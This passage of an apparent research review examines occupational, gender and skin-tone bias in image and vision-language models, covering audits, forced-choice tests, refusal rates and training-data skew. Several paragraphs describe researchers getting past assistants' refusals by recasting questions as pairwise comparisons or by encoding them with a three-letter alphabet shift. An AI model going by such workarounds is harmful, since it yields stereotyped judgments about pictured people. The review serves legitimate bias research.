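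The researchers tested whether particular pairs of skin tones caused more changes than others. Seven tones make 21 pairs for each model, so about one pair per model should pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. Several passed, but nearly all were no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The researchers suggest that the models may respond to appearance in general without being biased against a particular skin tone, or that the videos weren't realistic enough to reveal such a bias.

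An earlier study found little effect of gender on action recognition. The three models were all trained on Kinetics, a collection of about 306,000 YouTube clips of 400 actions. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) checked the collection for imbalances in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*. In 340 of the actions, either neither gender dominated or viewers mostly could not tell the person's gender, for example because only the hands were visible. The exceptions included dunking a basketball, which mostly showed men, and cheerleading, mostly women.

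Classifiers trained on these clips showed little sign of bias in actions performed mostly by one gender. For example, they correctly labelled every video of a woman playing poker, although most of the players were men. Kay and colleagues suggest that the classifiers could rely on objects and movement instead of the person's appearance. However, the classifiers often mislabelled crying when the person was not a baby, and did better on adults wrestling in a ring than on children wrestling at home.

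These findings are compatible with the skin-tone results, because one study looked at gender and the other at skin tone. The 2017 check was also preliminary and too small to rule out a moderate gap. Each action had 100 test videos, so if 15 of the poker videos showed women, a classifier that was wrong about one woman in ten would still have about a 20% chance of getting all of them right. Kay and colleagues also compared different people in different videos, whereas the simulated videos repeat exactly the same movement, which makes a change in the label much easier to detect.

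### Whether stereotyped errors do more harm

Recall counts every wrong label equally, but people may react to some errors differently than others. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes...* with photo searches that returned the wrong pictures. The errors involved objects, not jobs, but several of the objects suggest a role. One participant explained the link between women and ovens by the stereotype that women are always in the kitchen while men go out to work.

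The researchers first asked 80 Americans which of 80 common objects people stereotypically associate with men or women. More than half agreed on only 13 objects, such as handbags for women and ties for men. Nobody chose the keyboard, although earlier research had treated keyboards as stereotypically male. Researchers therefore can't rely on their own intuitions to decide which errors are stereotyped.

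In the main experiment, 600 people saw a page of search results with one of three kinds of error. A search for "oven" might wrongly return pictures of women, which repeats a stereotype, or of men, which goes against it. A search for "bowl" that wrongly returned pictures of women served as a neutral error. The researchers then measured participants' beliefs about men and women, their attitudes to women and how they labelled new pictures, and found no significant differences between the groups. However, one page of search results is very little exposure, and the researchers think long-term studies would be better at detecting such effects.

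A separate group of 100 people rated how personally harmful they found each kind of error, from 0 to 9. Women rated errors that repeated a stereotype 1.06 points higher than neutral errors and 0.73 points higher than errors that went against a stereotype. For men, the difference between stereotype-repeating and neutral errors was 0.18 points and not statistically significant.

A larger study with 300 people and more objects found that women were again more upset by errors that repeated a stereotype, but men were more upset by errors that went against one. The men reacted mainly to errors about things people wear, such as software wrongly detecting lipstick or a skirt in a picture of a man. Wang and colleagues suggest that such errors may threaten some men's sense of masculinity or provoke hostility to transgender people. They argue that developers should not automatically give these reactions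 the same weight as women's.

If the same holds for occupations, calling a woman doctor a nurse would feel worse to many women than calling her a pharmacist, although both errors lower recall equally. FACET's gaps don't separate these errors, because they measure how often CLIP missed women gardeners but not what it called them. Some evidence suggests that skewed pictures of jobs also affect beliefs. Wang and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which image searches for occupations showed too many men or women, and participants' estimates of who does those jobs shifted slightly in the same direction. Neither experiment used wrong labels, so the effect of mislabelling a worker's job on people's beliefs remains untested.

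## Jobs assigned when the picture does not show them

Researchers measure recall gaps on photographs that show the work. A plain portrait has no correct job label, so they instead compare the jobs a system assigns to different groups of people. This is easiest when everyone pictured does the same work.

### Portraits of members of Congress

Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, sent the official portraits of the members of the 115th US Congress to Google Cloud Vision, an image-tagging service. The sitters hold the same office, wear business dress and look into the camera, mostly in front of a plain background. The main sign of public office is a flag, which appears in many of the portraits. Apart from hair and clothes, the men's and women's portraits differ little.

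The researchers sorted the labels by hand into types and estimated how many labels of each type a portrait would receive, adjusting for party, race and age.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for physical traits, per portrait | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Labels for occupations, per portrait | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Portraits that Google labelled "smile" | over 90% | under 25% |
| Portraits in which the researchers saw a smile | 91% | 86% |
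| Portraits in which Google detected a woman or a man | 75.5% | 85.8% |

Google labelled Senator Steve Daines "official", "businessperson" and "spokesperson". It labelled Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard "television presenter", along with labels for her smile and black hair. "Television presenter" was the only occupation Google gave to women more often than to men, while "white collar worker" and "military officer" went mostly to men. Google's smile labels were about right for the women but missed most of the smiling men, although the researchers found many expressions hard to classify and advise against using the smile label.

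To check whether the labels were correct, the researchers paid online workers to look at 9,250 pictures that members of Congress had posted on Twitter. Each worker saw a picture with five possible labels, some from Google and the rest taken at random from other pictures, and ticked those that applied. The workers mostly accepted Google's labels and rejected the random ones. Schwemmer and colleagues conclude that labels can be correct and still biased. Google returned about five labels for a picture that hundreds of words would fit, so the bias can lie in which correct labels it returned. By the researchers' count, women were only 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair, yet more than half of the women and hardly any of the men received the label "hairstyle".

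This explanation works for hair but less well for jobs. "Television presenter" is incorrect for a sitting congresswoman, as is "military officer" for a sitting senator. Google gave wrong jobs to both women and men, but the men's carried more authority. The workers' approval doesn't change this, because they judged the Twitter pictures, not the portraits.

Amazon's and Microsoft's services showed the same pattern as Google's. Amazon's labelled men "attorney" and "executive" and women "teen", "girl" and "kid", although no one pictured was younger than 34. Microsoft's labelled some women's portraits "cake" and "kitchen" when the pictures showed neither.

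OpenAI's researchers repeated the test on CLIP, using a list that combined the labels from all three services. *Evaluating CLIP* reports that the model assigned "executive" and "doctor" disproportionately to men. It assigned only four occupations more often to women: "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge". The last of these does not fit a simple ranking by status. Google and OpenAI built their systems separately, so both probably learned to link women in business dress with television from pictures and captions that their training data had in common.

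### The same people in front of different backgrounds

The background hardly varied in the Congress portraits. For *To “See” is to Stereotype*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020) took 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression, and pasted each person in front of eight different scenes. They chose four scenes as stereotypically feminine, such as a wedding dress shop and a nursery, and four as stereotypically masculine, such as a mechanic's garage and a sports bar. They sent the pictures to five commercial taggers in December 2019.

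The study mainly measured gender. The researchers counted a tagger as describing a woman if it used more feminine than masculine tags, and as describing a man if it used more masculine than feminine tags. Clarifai and Amazon were the only services that recognised both the scenes and the people's gender with any consistency. The photographs showed 307 women and 290 men.

| Background | Clarifai: women | Clarifai: men | Amazon: women | Amazon: men |
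|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 359 | 329 | 67 |
| Wedding dress shop | 370 | 115 | 9 | 46 |
| Nursery | 217 | 325 | 40 | 148 |
| Mechanic's garage | 17 | 404 | 0 | 208 |
| Sports bar | 250 | 307 | 31 | 43 |

The backgrounds clearly changed the tags, though not always in the direction of the stereotype. Clarifai described at least 63 men as women in front of the dress shop, and at most 17 of the 307 women as women in front of the garage. Amazon gave nobody in front of the garage mostly feminine tags. But the sports bar nearly doubled the number of people Clarifai described as women, and the nursery more than doubled the number Amazon described as men. The researchers used only one photograph for each scene, so the effect of the sports bar might come from its colours or lighting.

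Part of the change occurs because taggers return a limited number of tags, so a busy background leaves fewer to describe the person. This explains why gendered tags became rarer in many scenes, but not why the taggers labeled the same people as women in a dress shop and as men in a garage.

The study does not report how often each background produced a job label. To check whether a tagger had recognised a scene, the researchers looked for related words, including "auto mechanic" for the garage, "chef" for the restaurant kitchen and "barmaid" for the bar. A tagger that called a woman in a grey T-shirt a barmaid would therefore have counted as recognising the bar, but in a photo library the tag would misstate her job.

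In one example from Barlas and colleagues, IBM's Watson tagged a plain portrait of a man "actor". When the researchers put him in front of a dress shop, Watson dropped "actor" and listed a women's cape and a women's scarf, neither of which he was wearing. Amazon used none of the tags that the researchers classed as abstract, a group that includes occupations. In another study it had called congressmen attorneys and executives, so its job labels may depend more on a suit than on a face, although Amazon could also have changed its service between the two studies.

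### Thirty-two jobs for a cropped face

Cropping a photograph to the face removes most of the background and clothing. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (Desai, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) tested five open models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on 420 such portraits of adults. The portraits came from FairFace, a collection labelled by race, gender and age, and included 30 for each combination of seven racial groups and two genders. The models had to choose from 32 labels, which included doctor, pilot, plumber and farmer as well as "homemaker" and "criminal". The prompt told them to pick a label "despite the limited context".

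The models gave "homemaker" and "social worker" more often to women, and "criminal" and "business owner" more often to men. They gave "homemaker" and "social worker" to Indian women more often than to women in any other group. The paper charts only these four labels, so it doesn't show how often doctors, farmers or plumbers came up, or for whom.

When Desai and colleagues then had the models explain their choices, the skew between groups remained. The highest counts for "homemaker", "criminal" and "business owner" fell, while the highest count for "social worker" rose. The "criminal" count fell from 8 to 5, but the paper describes this figure both as a peak and as a cumulative total. If it is the total, 8 of 2,100 answers were "criminal", far fewer than the 66 or so that random picking would produce. If it is the peak for one group, 8 of 150 answers were "criminal", or about 5%. Either way,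 a drop of three answers is too small to show that asking for reasons helps.

The reasons themselves are more informative:

| What the model mentioned | Job it gave | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A turban | Farmer | Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) |
| A turban | Criminal | Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion) |
| A turban and a beard | Homemaker | LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion) |
| A man's smile | Engineer | Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion) |
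| A woman's smile | Homemaker | Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion) |
| South Asian appearance | Engineer, scientist, data analyst | Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) |

Gemma's explanation for "farmer" was that farmers in parts of South Asia commonly wear turbans and that the man's appearance suggested a rural setting. The crop showed little besides his head. So a model can label someone a farmer because of a headdress. This differs from the fault in VIGNETTE, where models failed to recognise farming that was supposed to be in the picture.

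Qwen2.5-VL cited a smile as the reason for two different jobs, so the smile can't explain why the jobs differed. The most likely explanation is the person's apparent gender. Desai and colleagues suspect that the models often choose a job first and produce a justification afterwards. However, they picked these cases to illustrate the problem, and a single pair of portraits differs in more than gender.

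Some of the crops also contained evidence of the person's job. One showed a person speaking into a microphone, and the model's top answer was "musician". In another, a model identified a man in a red hat as a police officer, and the researchers accepted the hat as part of a uniform. These guesses are reasonable, so the share of unfounded answers is somewhat lower than the design suggests.

### Searching for faces that fit a job

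With CLIP-type models, researchers can start from a job title and find the faces that best match it. Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) did this for 33 healthcare roles in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*. For each role, they gave four models a caption such as "Photo of a dentist", ranked FairFace portraits by how well they matched it, and kept the top 100.

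On average across the models, men made up 4% of the faces for nurses, 21% for speech therapists, 68% for surgeons, 82% for cardiologists and 91% for ambulance drivers. The 49% average for dermatologists combines two models that returned 78% and 81% men with two that returned 24% and 13%. The models agreed closely only on roles with strong stereotypes, such as nurse, ambulance driver and hospital guard.

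The claim in the paper's title has weaker support than these figures. Indian faces made up about a third of the top 100 for surgeons, compared with a seventh if all groups were equally represented. But in one of the models, Indian faces were the largest group for 28 of the 33 roles, so that model seems to link them with hospital work in general, or perhaps with the wording of the prompt, rather than with surgery.

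A top-100 list also exaggerates differences between groups. Suppose women's scores for "nurse" averaged half a standard deviation higher than men's, so that a random woman outscored a random man 64% of the time. If the search covered all 108,501 FairFace portraits, half of them of women, about 85 of the top 100 would be women. A photo search shows users only the top of such a list, so top-100 figures are realistic for search, but they would overstate the bias of a system that labels pictures one at a time.

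In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) used four models to compare 220 faces with 150 statements about emotional, cognitive, domestic, technical, professional and physical work. Each statement's score is its mean cosine similarity to the men's faces minus its mean similarity to the women's. To see how large a gap chance would produce, they shuffled the faces into two random groups and recalculated the scores. In all four models, the real gaps were 1.8 to 2 times as large as the shuffled ones.

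The shuffling is a good control, but the paper's other figures are hard to trust. One table lists 320 statements instead of 150. Domestic labour comes out as the most male category, with a score of 1.18, but its confidence interval, which runs from 0.097 down to 0.080, excludes that score. Technical labour comes out as the most female category. Yet the statements most strongly linked to men include "firefighter", "carpenter" and "engineer", and those linked to women include "nurse" and "caregiver". The results for individual statements match the findings of Siddiqui and colleagues, and the category scores are probably mistaken.

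### What a forced choice measures

Most of these tests do not let the model decline to answer. Suppose a model, free to say anything about a portrait, would reply "I can't tell" 95 times in 100, "farmer" three times and "lawyer" twice. If it must choose between farmer and lawyer, only the slight three-to-two preference for farmer remains. If the software then always takes the likelier option, the model answers "farmer" for every such portrait. The test has found a real association, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how often a user would see the word "farmer".

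Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*, defend forcing models to choose between two answers. They showed seven open models faces with and without a beauty filter and asked them to pick one of two words, such as "confident" and "insecure", in 91 scenarios that included stereotyped jobs. They allowed no neutral answer because it would add noise and make bias harder to measure. They also argue that users of general-purpose models expect answers, so any bias will appear whether or not the developers had forced choices in mind.

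Tests that force a model to choose a job resemble some real uses. CLIP has to choose from its list, and a company that fills in an "occupation" field for every picture in its library forces a choice each time. Such tests are less realistic for a chatbot, which can decline to answer. The wording of the prompt also matters. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses prompts that tell the model to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if those judgments reflect stereotypes, and to answer with one letter. A model that follows this instruction well will give stereotyped answers, so the test measures whether the model knows the stereotypes, which any well-read person also knows.

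Asking models both open and forced questions about the same pictures would separate these possibilities. Marin-Llobet and colleagues did this for gender. They made models guess whether a faceless worker was male or female, and also asked them to describe what the person was doing, to see whether they would mention gender unprompted. The occupation tests on faces include no such comparison.

### Tests that accept "cannot tell"

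Some newer benchmarks treat declining as the right answer. In *DeepBias*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write questions that the picture cannot answer, offer the options "yes", "no" and "cannot determine", and count any "yes" or "no" as bias. They also ban words like "probably" from the questions, because statistics could justify an answer about what is likely. Their questions concern harmful traits and behaviour, such as whether someone committed a crime, but the rule would easily apply to "Is this person a lawyer?"

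A test that uses only plain portraits and counts declining to name a job as correct would give 100% to a model that never names any job, even though that model would be useless for a photograph of a surgeon operating. HumaniBench has the opposite fault, because it marks "Uncertain" as wrong and so gives no credit for declining. A fair test of occupations would include both plain portraits and pictures that show the job, and would give credit for naming the job where the evidence is there and for declining where it is not.

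Graders also have to decide what counts as declining. *CSR-Bench* (2026) instructs its grader to accept any sign that the model finds the judgment impossible or unreliable, whether or not it uses the word "refuse". Under that rule, some of the answers that Desai and colleagues collected might count as declining. For one portrait, Qwen2.5-VL listed engineer, scientist and data analyst, then said that nothing in the picture indicated an occupation and that its choices were educated guesses. A user who read the whole reply would see this warning, but it would be missing from a database that stored only the labels.

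### What deployed assistants do

Commercial assistants often refuse to judge people in pictures, which makes the older tests hard to run on them. In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro multiple-choice questions about the income, education, politics and religion of people in photographs, and all three refused to answer. But all three answered when asked whether the person in one picture earned more than the person in another. GPT-4V and Gemini also answered the multiple-choice questions when the researchers disguised them by shifting each letter three places in the alphabet.

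Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) measured refusals more widely in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*. They drew 300 prompts from each of four bias benchmarks and checked by hand whether each reply was usable. The figures are the percentages of prompts the models refused.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | InternVL3.5 (38 billion) | Gemma 3 (27 billion) | Qwen2.5-VL (32 billion) |
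|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBBench | 83% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| ModScan | 49% | 98% | 63% | 61% | 94% |
| VLA-gender | 97% | 98% | 71% | 86% | 90% |
| Pairs | 52% | 81% | 61% | 41% | 35% |

The Pairs benchmark includes questions such as whether the person pictured is a chief executive or a secretary. GPT-5 gave a usable reply to about half of the benchmark's prompts, but it may not have picked a job half the time, because the benchmark also includes requests for stories and descriptions, which models rarely refuse. The open models also refused often. Smaller versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL named a job for the people in Desai and colleagues' portraits, but they were told to do so despite the lack of context.

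To avoid the refusals, Hirota and colleagues attached a FairFace portrait with the note "I've attached my photo" and asked for a story about an imaginary person instead of asking about the person pictured. None of the five models in the table refused these requests. Mechanics appeared more often in stories for men, and nurses more often in stories for women. Health workers appeared more often for Black users, and lawyers more often for white users.

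The researchers scored 20 models on how much the frequency of characters' traits, including occupation and personality, differed between groups of users, from 0 for no difference to 100 for the greatest possible difference. For gender, GPT-5 scored 14.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.6 and GPT-4o 26.3, while the 16 open models ranged from 21.4 to 48.0. Newer versions did not always do better, since the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.3. Each group had only 500 stories spread over many possible jobs, so even an unbiased model would score somewhat above zero by chance. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for judging any one of them.

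A story about a mechanic does not imply that the user is one. The photograph may affect only the character's gender, with the language model then supplying a job it associates with that gender. If so, the fault would lie mostly in the text side of the model, and better image recognition would not remove it. Hirota and colleagues accept matching the character's gender to the user's as harmless personalisation, but they do not accept changing the job.

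The photographs in VisBias do show people's jobs, and the same habit affected plain descriptions of them. Huang and colleagues included equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, yet "doctor" was among the words that most distinguished Gemini 1.5 Pro's and LLaVA's descriptions of men. This was not true of GPT-4V or GPT-4o. The study by Hirota and colleagues appeared in August 2026, but the newest commercial models it tested date from 2025, so assistants released since then may refuse more or less often.

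## How training images shape the errors

When a model picks "farmer" for a cropped face, the picture shows no farming, so the association must come from the model's training. Training data can cause errors in two ways, which this section calls scarcity and skew. Scarcity means that a job or activity seldom appears in the data, so the model has few chances to learn what it looks like. This might explain why VIGNETTE's models did worse on coal miners than on doctors. Skew means that a job appears mostly with one kind of person, so the model comes to rely on who is pictured, which might explain why CLIP recognises women nurses better than men nurses.

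### Scarce concepts

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured scarcity by counting how often 4,029 concepts occurred in several training sets. The concepts came from 27 tests of image models and included objects, scenes and activities such as diving and brushing teeth. The largest training set was LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images with their accompanying text.

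The researchers searched the captions for each concept's name and ran a tagging model over the images to check whether the thing was visible. They counted only the pairs in which the caption and the image agreed. When they compared these counts with the accuracy of CLIP-type models trained on the same data, they found a regular pattern:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of matching pairs, a is a constant and b is the gain from having ten times as many pairs. Going from 100 pairs to 1,000 therefore helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The table gives average accuracy for concepts grouped by number of matching pairs.

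| Model and training set | No pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium model, CC-12M (12 million pairs) | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| Small model, LAION-400M | 47.4% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 65.0% |
| Large model, LAION-400M | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

Each tenfold increase in matching pairs added about 6 points for models trained on LAION-400M and about 10 for those trained on the smaller set. The LAION-400M models did surprisingly well on concepts with no matching pairs. The researchers warn that the counts are noisy because the search and the tagger both miss pictures, so a model may have seen a concept whose count is zero.

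Common concepts might also score well because the training set contains near copies of the test pictures. To check, the researchers used a model trained without the 50 million pairs most similar to the tests. Its accuracy was much lower overall but still rose with concept counts. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) provides better evidence that scarcity itself causes errors. It describes a training method that shows the model rare concepts more often. The resulting model was more accurate than a standard one on rare ImageNet classes after seeing half as many samples, and almost as accurate on common classes.

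More than two-thirds of the concepts that Udandarao and colleagues counted were very rare. They collected 130,000 new pictures of the 290 rarest, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. One of OpenAI's CLIP models scored 63.3% on ImageNet but 33.5% on the new pictures. The best model they tried scored 83.4% on ImageNet and 71.9% on the new pictures, so the gap shrinks as models improve. Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a wormsnake is hard to tell from other small brown snakes however many pictures a model has seen.

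Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, counted only captions, but more carefully. They had a language model list other names for each concept and discard captions that used the word in another sense, such as those about Tiger Woods for "tiger". They too found that models did worse on rarer concepts. CLIP correctly identified 60% to 80% of ImageNet pictures overall, but less than 10% of those in each of more than ten classes, including the night snake.

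"The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models" also found that a label can be rare in training captions even when the thing it names is common. "ATM" appears ten times as often as "cash machine" in LAION's captions, and replacing labels with their most common synonyms made the models more accurate. Captions might likewise call the same worker a trash collector, a garbage man or a refuse worker, so a model could score poorly on one job title because that title is rare, even if it recognizes the job under another name.

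A high count does not guarantee good recognition either. Udandarao and colleagues noticed that accuracy sometimes fell for the most frequent words. They attribute this to ambiguous words, such as "watch" and "park", and to very broad ones, such as "dog". Many job titles are ambiguous too. "Pilot" can mean the first episode of a television series, "miner" can mean a computer that produces cryptocurrency, and "cook", "porter" and "farmer" are also surnames.

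VIGNETTE also pairs jobs with unrelated activities, combinations that may be rare in training images. A model may have seen many coal miners and many people doing yoga but hardly any coal miners doing yoga. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) studies this problem by counting which words appear together in LAION-400M's captions. It compares accuracy on the 5% of test inputs with the most strongly associated words and the 5% with the least, and treats the difference as the accuracy lost to unusual combinations. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) studies the same question by counting what appears in the images themselves. It counts only physical objects because actions are harder to label in pictures, so "plumbing" or "farming" would be much harder to count than "pipe"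 or "tractor".

### Counts for occupation words

None of the 17 classification tests that Udandarao and colleagues used is about occupations. The closest study of people is *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), which links a model's accuracy on each emotion to how often the emotion's name appears in Google Books. The link was consistent across languages, but a word's frequency in books is only a rough guide to how many pictures of that emotion a model has seen.

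In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give counts for jobs, based on a search of LAION-400M for captions that contained a job title and at least one gendered pronoun, such as "her".

| Word | Captions with a gendered pronoun |
|---|---|
| Nurse | 18,742 |
| Assistant | 12,423 |
| CEO | 11,939 |
| Farmer | 11,493 |
| Maid | 6,917 |
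| Porter | 2,784 |
| Housekeeper | 787 |

Farmers appear almost as often as chief executives, and nurses more often than either. Maids, porters and housekeepers are rarer, which would fit the idea that low-status jobs appear less often. But these seven words are a poor sample of occupations, because the researchers chose them for the strong gender stereotypes CLIP had shown. The counts also leave out every caption without a pronoun.

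The caption counts give a rough idea of how much scarcity could matter. Nurses have about 24 times as many captions as housekeepers. If the relation that Udandarao and colleagues found held for jobs, and the full counts had the same ratio, a model trained on LAION-400M would be about 8 or 9 percentage points more accurate on nurses than on housekeepers. It would be about equally accurate on farmers and chief executives. Scarcity could therefore make a noticeable difference only where one job is many times rarer than another.

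Caption counts also miss pictures whose captions don't name the job. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) points out that such counts measure how often people mention a word, not how often they describe something visible. A photograph of miners captioned with the name of the pit and a date would add nothing to the count for "miner". It might still teach a model what miners look like, but not that the word "miner" applies to them.

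Decisions about which web pages to keep may affect some occupations more than others. *AboutMe* (2024) used web pages where people describe themselves to examine the quality filters that developers apply to text for language models. Different filters favoured pages by correspondents, game developers and data scientists, and removed many by home inspectors, estate agents and quilters. The study covers text, not images. Estate agents are not among the lowest-status occupations, and filters may remove their pages because they read like advertisements.

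No one seems to have shown that low-status jobs are rarer in training images. The published counts don't cover coal miners, pilots or plumbers, so there are no figures to show that scarcity explains even VIGNETTE's best-known contrast.

### Who appears in online pictures of jobs

There is much more evidence of gender skew in online images. In 2018 the Pew Research Center compared Google's image results for various jobs with US labour statistics, and found that men were overrepresented in the results for most of the jobs. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) did a far larger study, *Online images amplify gender bias*. They took 3,495 words for kinds of people from WordNet, including jobs like "carpenter" and roles like "neighbour", and downloaded Google's top 100 images for each. Three people judged the gender of each face. The researchers scored each word's images from −1 (all women)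 to 1 (all men), and scored the word's use in text on the same scale, by how closely it was associated with men or women in Google News articles.

The text and image measures had a moderate correlation of 0.5, but the images were more skewed for both male-leaning and female-leaning words. Across 685 occupations with census data, the average score was 0 in the text, 0.08 in the census (54% men) and 0.15 in the images (57.5% men). The share of men in Google's pictures was therefore about 3.5 percentage points higher than in the workforce. This average difference is small, but the differences for particular jobs can be large.

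In a later study, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined age in almost 1.4 million images and videos from Google, YouTube, Flickr, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. Women appeared younger than men on every platform. Among celebrities whose real ages the researchers knew, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb and 5.4 years younger in Google's images. The US workforce, by contrast, has no systematic age difference between women and men.

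The same study is the only one here to connect pictures with occupational status. The researchers had 1,002 Americans rate the status of 867 occupations. In Google's images, men were more likely to look older than women in jobs with higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.08. The correlations with a standard measure of prestige and with earnings were both 0.11, so each accounts for about 1% of the variation. These results concern the ages of the people shown, not how many pictures each job has. However, comparing the status ratings with caption counts for the same occupations could settle the question of scarcity.

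Search results and training data both come from the web, and web collections tend to resemble one another. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the concept counts of four training sets that different teams had assembled in different ways. Models therefore probably learn from pictures with a skew similar to that of search results.

### How skew turns into errors

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined the training pictures. For each of 62 occupations, they drew 500 examples whose captions named the job, from the English part of a larger LAION collection. They used only pictures with a single face and classified gender with CLIP, whose judgments matched the majority view of human annotators for 98% of a 200-image sample. Women made up 89% of the nurses, 41% of the doctors, 30% of the pilots,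 18% of the mechanics and 15% of the chief executives.

These shares alone are enough to cause errors. Suppose a photograph shows someone in scrubs who could equally be a nurse or a doctor, and the training set has equal numbers of pictures of nurses and doctors. A model that had learned only these shares would work out the chance of "nurse" as follows.

| Person pictured | Calculation | Chance of "nurse" |
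|---|---|---|
| Woman | 89 ÷ (89 + 41) | 68% |
| Man | 11 ÷ (11 + 59) | 16% |

If the model has to give a single answer, it will label every such woman a nurse and every such man a doctor, so it will mislabel all the women doctors and men nurses in these pictures. The skew matters less when the picture has better clues, such as a name badge or an operating table, because these can outweigh the person's gender.

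Captions make the problem worse. Seshadri and colleagues found that captions mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics but only 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. Women make up 18% of all the mechanics pictured, but only about 9% of those whose captions don't mention gender. The plain word "mechanic", which is what people normally put in a label list, therefore appears with pictures of men even more often than the overall share suggests.

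Image generators provide some evidence that models pass on these shares. Stable Diffusion, which learned from the same collection, at first seemed to exaggerate the gender skew of the jobs by an average of 12.6 percentage points. Comparing its pictures only with training examples whose captions resembled the prompts and did not mention gender reduced the figure to 4.4 points. Much of the apparent extra skew was therefore already in those examples.

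If skewed training images were the main cause of CLIP's recall gaps in FACET, the gaps should favour women in jobs where those images mostly show women. Seven occupations appear in both the LAION sample and the list of CLIP's largest gaps in FACET.

| Job | Women in the LAION pictures | Better recognised in FACET | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 89% | Women | 12.9 |
| Dancer | 81% | Women | 21.7 |
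| Hairdresser | 79% | Women | 5.2 |
| Student | 63% | Women | 12.8 |
| Singer | 58% | Men | 1.6 |
| Painter | 53% | Women | 6.1 |
| Reporter | 44% | Women | 16.0 |

Five of the seven jobs fit the pattern, and singers come close. But the size of the gap correlates only weakly with the share of women (about 0.24), and with so few jobs that is indistinguishable from zero. The comparison is also loose, because OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, and Gustafson and colleagues published only the largest gaps. Even so, the result for reporters shows that skew in the training images does not explain everything. CLIP's choice between similar labels, such as "reporter" and "speaker", may matter as much.

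### An audit of LAION-400M

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of skew so far and covers all of LAION-400M. It compares the gender skew of more than 2,000 words in the training data with the gender associations of CLIP models trained on it.

The researchers could download about 376 million of the pairs. A detector drew boxes around the people in the images, and the researchers discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because automatic gender labels don't reliably match human ones below that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images. These were too many to label by hand, so three vision-language models labelled a sample, and the researchers kept the examples on which the models agreed, relaxing this rule only for boxes that showed both men and women. They used these examples to train a classifier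 that labelled every box as male, female, mixed or unclear. The classifier was right for 97% of held-out boxes from the same source and for 90% of the people in FACET, where the researchers think some of the human labels are wrong.

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. For each word, the researchers then found every caption that contained it, kept the images that showed only men or only women, and measured the dataset's skew as the share of those images that showed women. The words came from two lists, one of which Guilbeault and colleagues had used in 2024. The researchers left out roughly 1,100 of the 3,710 words because they occurred fewer than 100 times. So scarcity affects words for people as well as those for snakes, although many of the removed words are not jobs.

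Next they measured how strongly a CLIP model associates each word with women or men:

d(c) = [mean of cos(w, c) over pictures of women − mean of cos(m, c) over pictures of men] / s

Here c is the text vector for the word, w and m are image vectors, cos is the cosine similarity that CLIP uses to match pictures with captions, and s is the standard deviation of the similarities over all the pictures. Dividing by s puts words on a common scale, because similarities vary much more for some words than for others. A positive d means the word fits pictures of women better.

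| Word (invented figures) | Mean for women | Mean for men | s | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.02 | (0.25 − 0.24) / 0.02 = 0.5 |
| Carpenter | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.02 | (0.20 − 0.23) / 0.02 = −1.5 |

At CLIP's usual scale, the 0.01 difference for "nurse" would make an average woman's odds of getting that label, rather than one that fits both genders equally, about 2.7 times an average man's.

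Finally, the researchers plotted d against the share of women in the training images for all the words and fitted a straight line to the points. They did this with three sets of test pictures.

| Test pictures | Correlation | R squared |
|---|---|---|
| CausalFace (generated faces) | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Phase (photographs from the web) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| LAION-400M | 0.84 | 0.71 |

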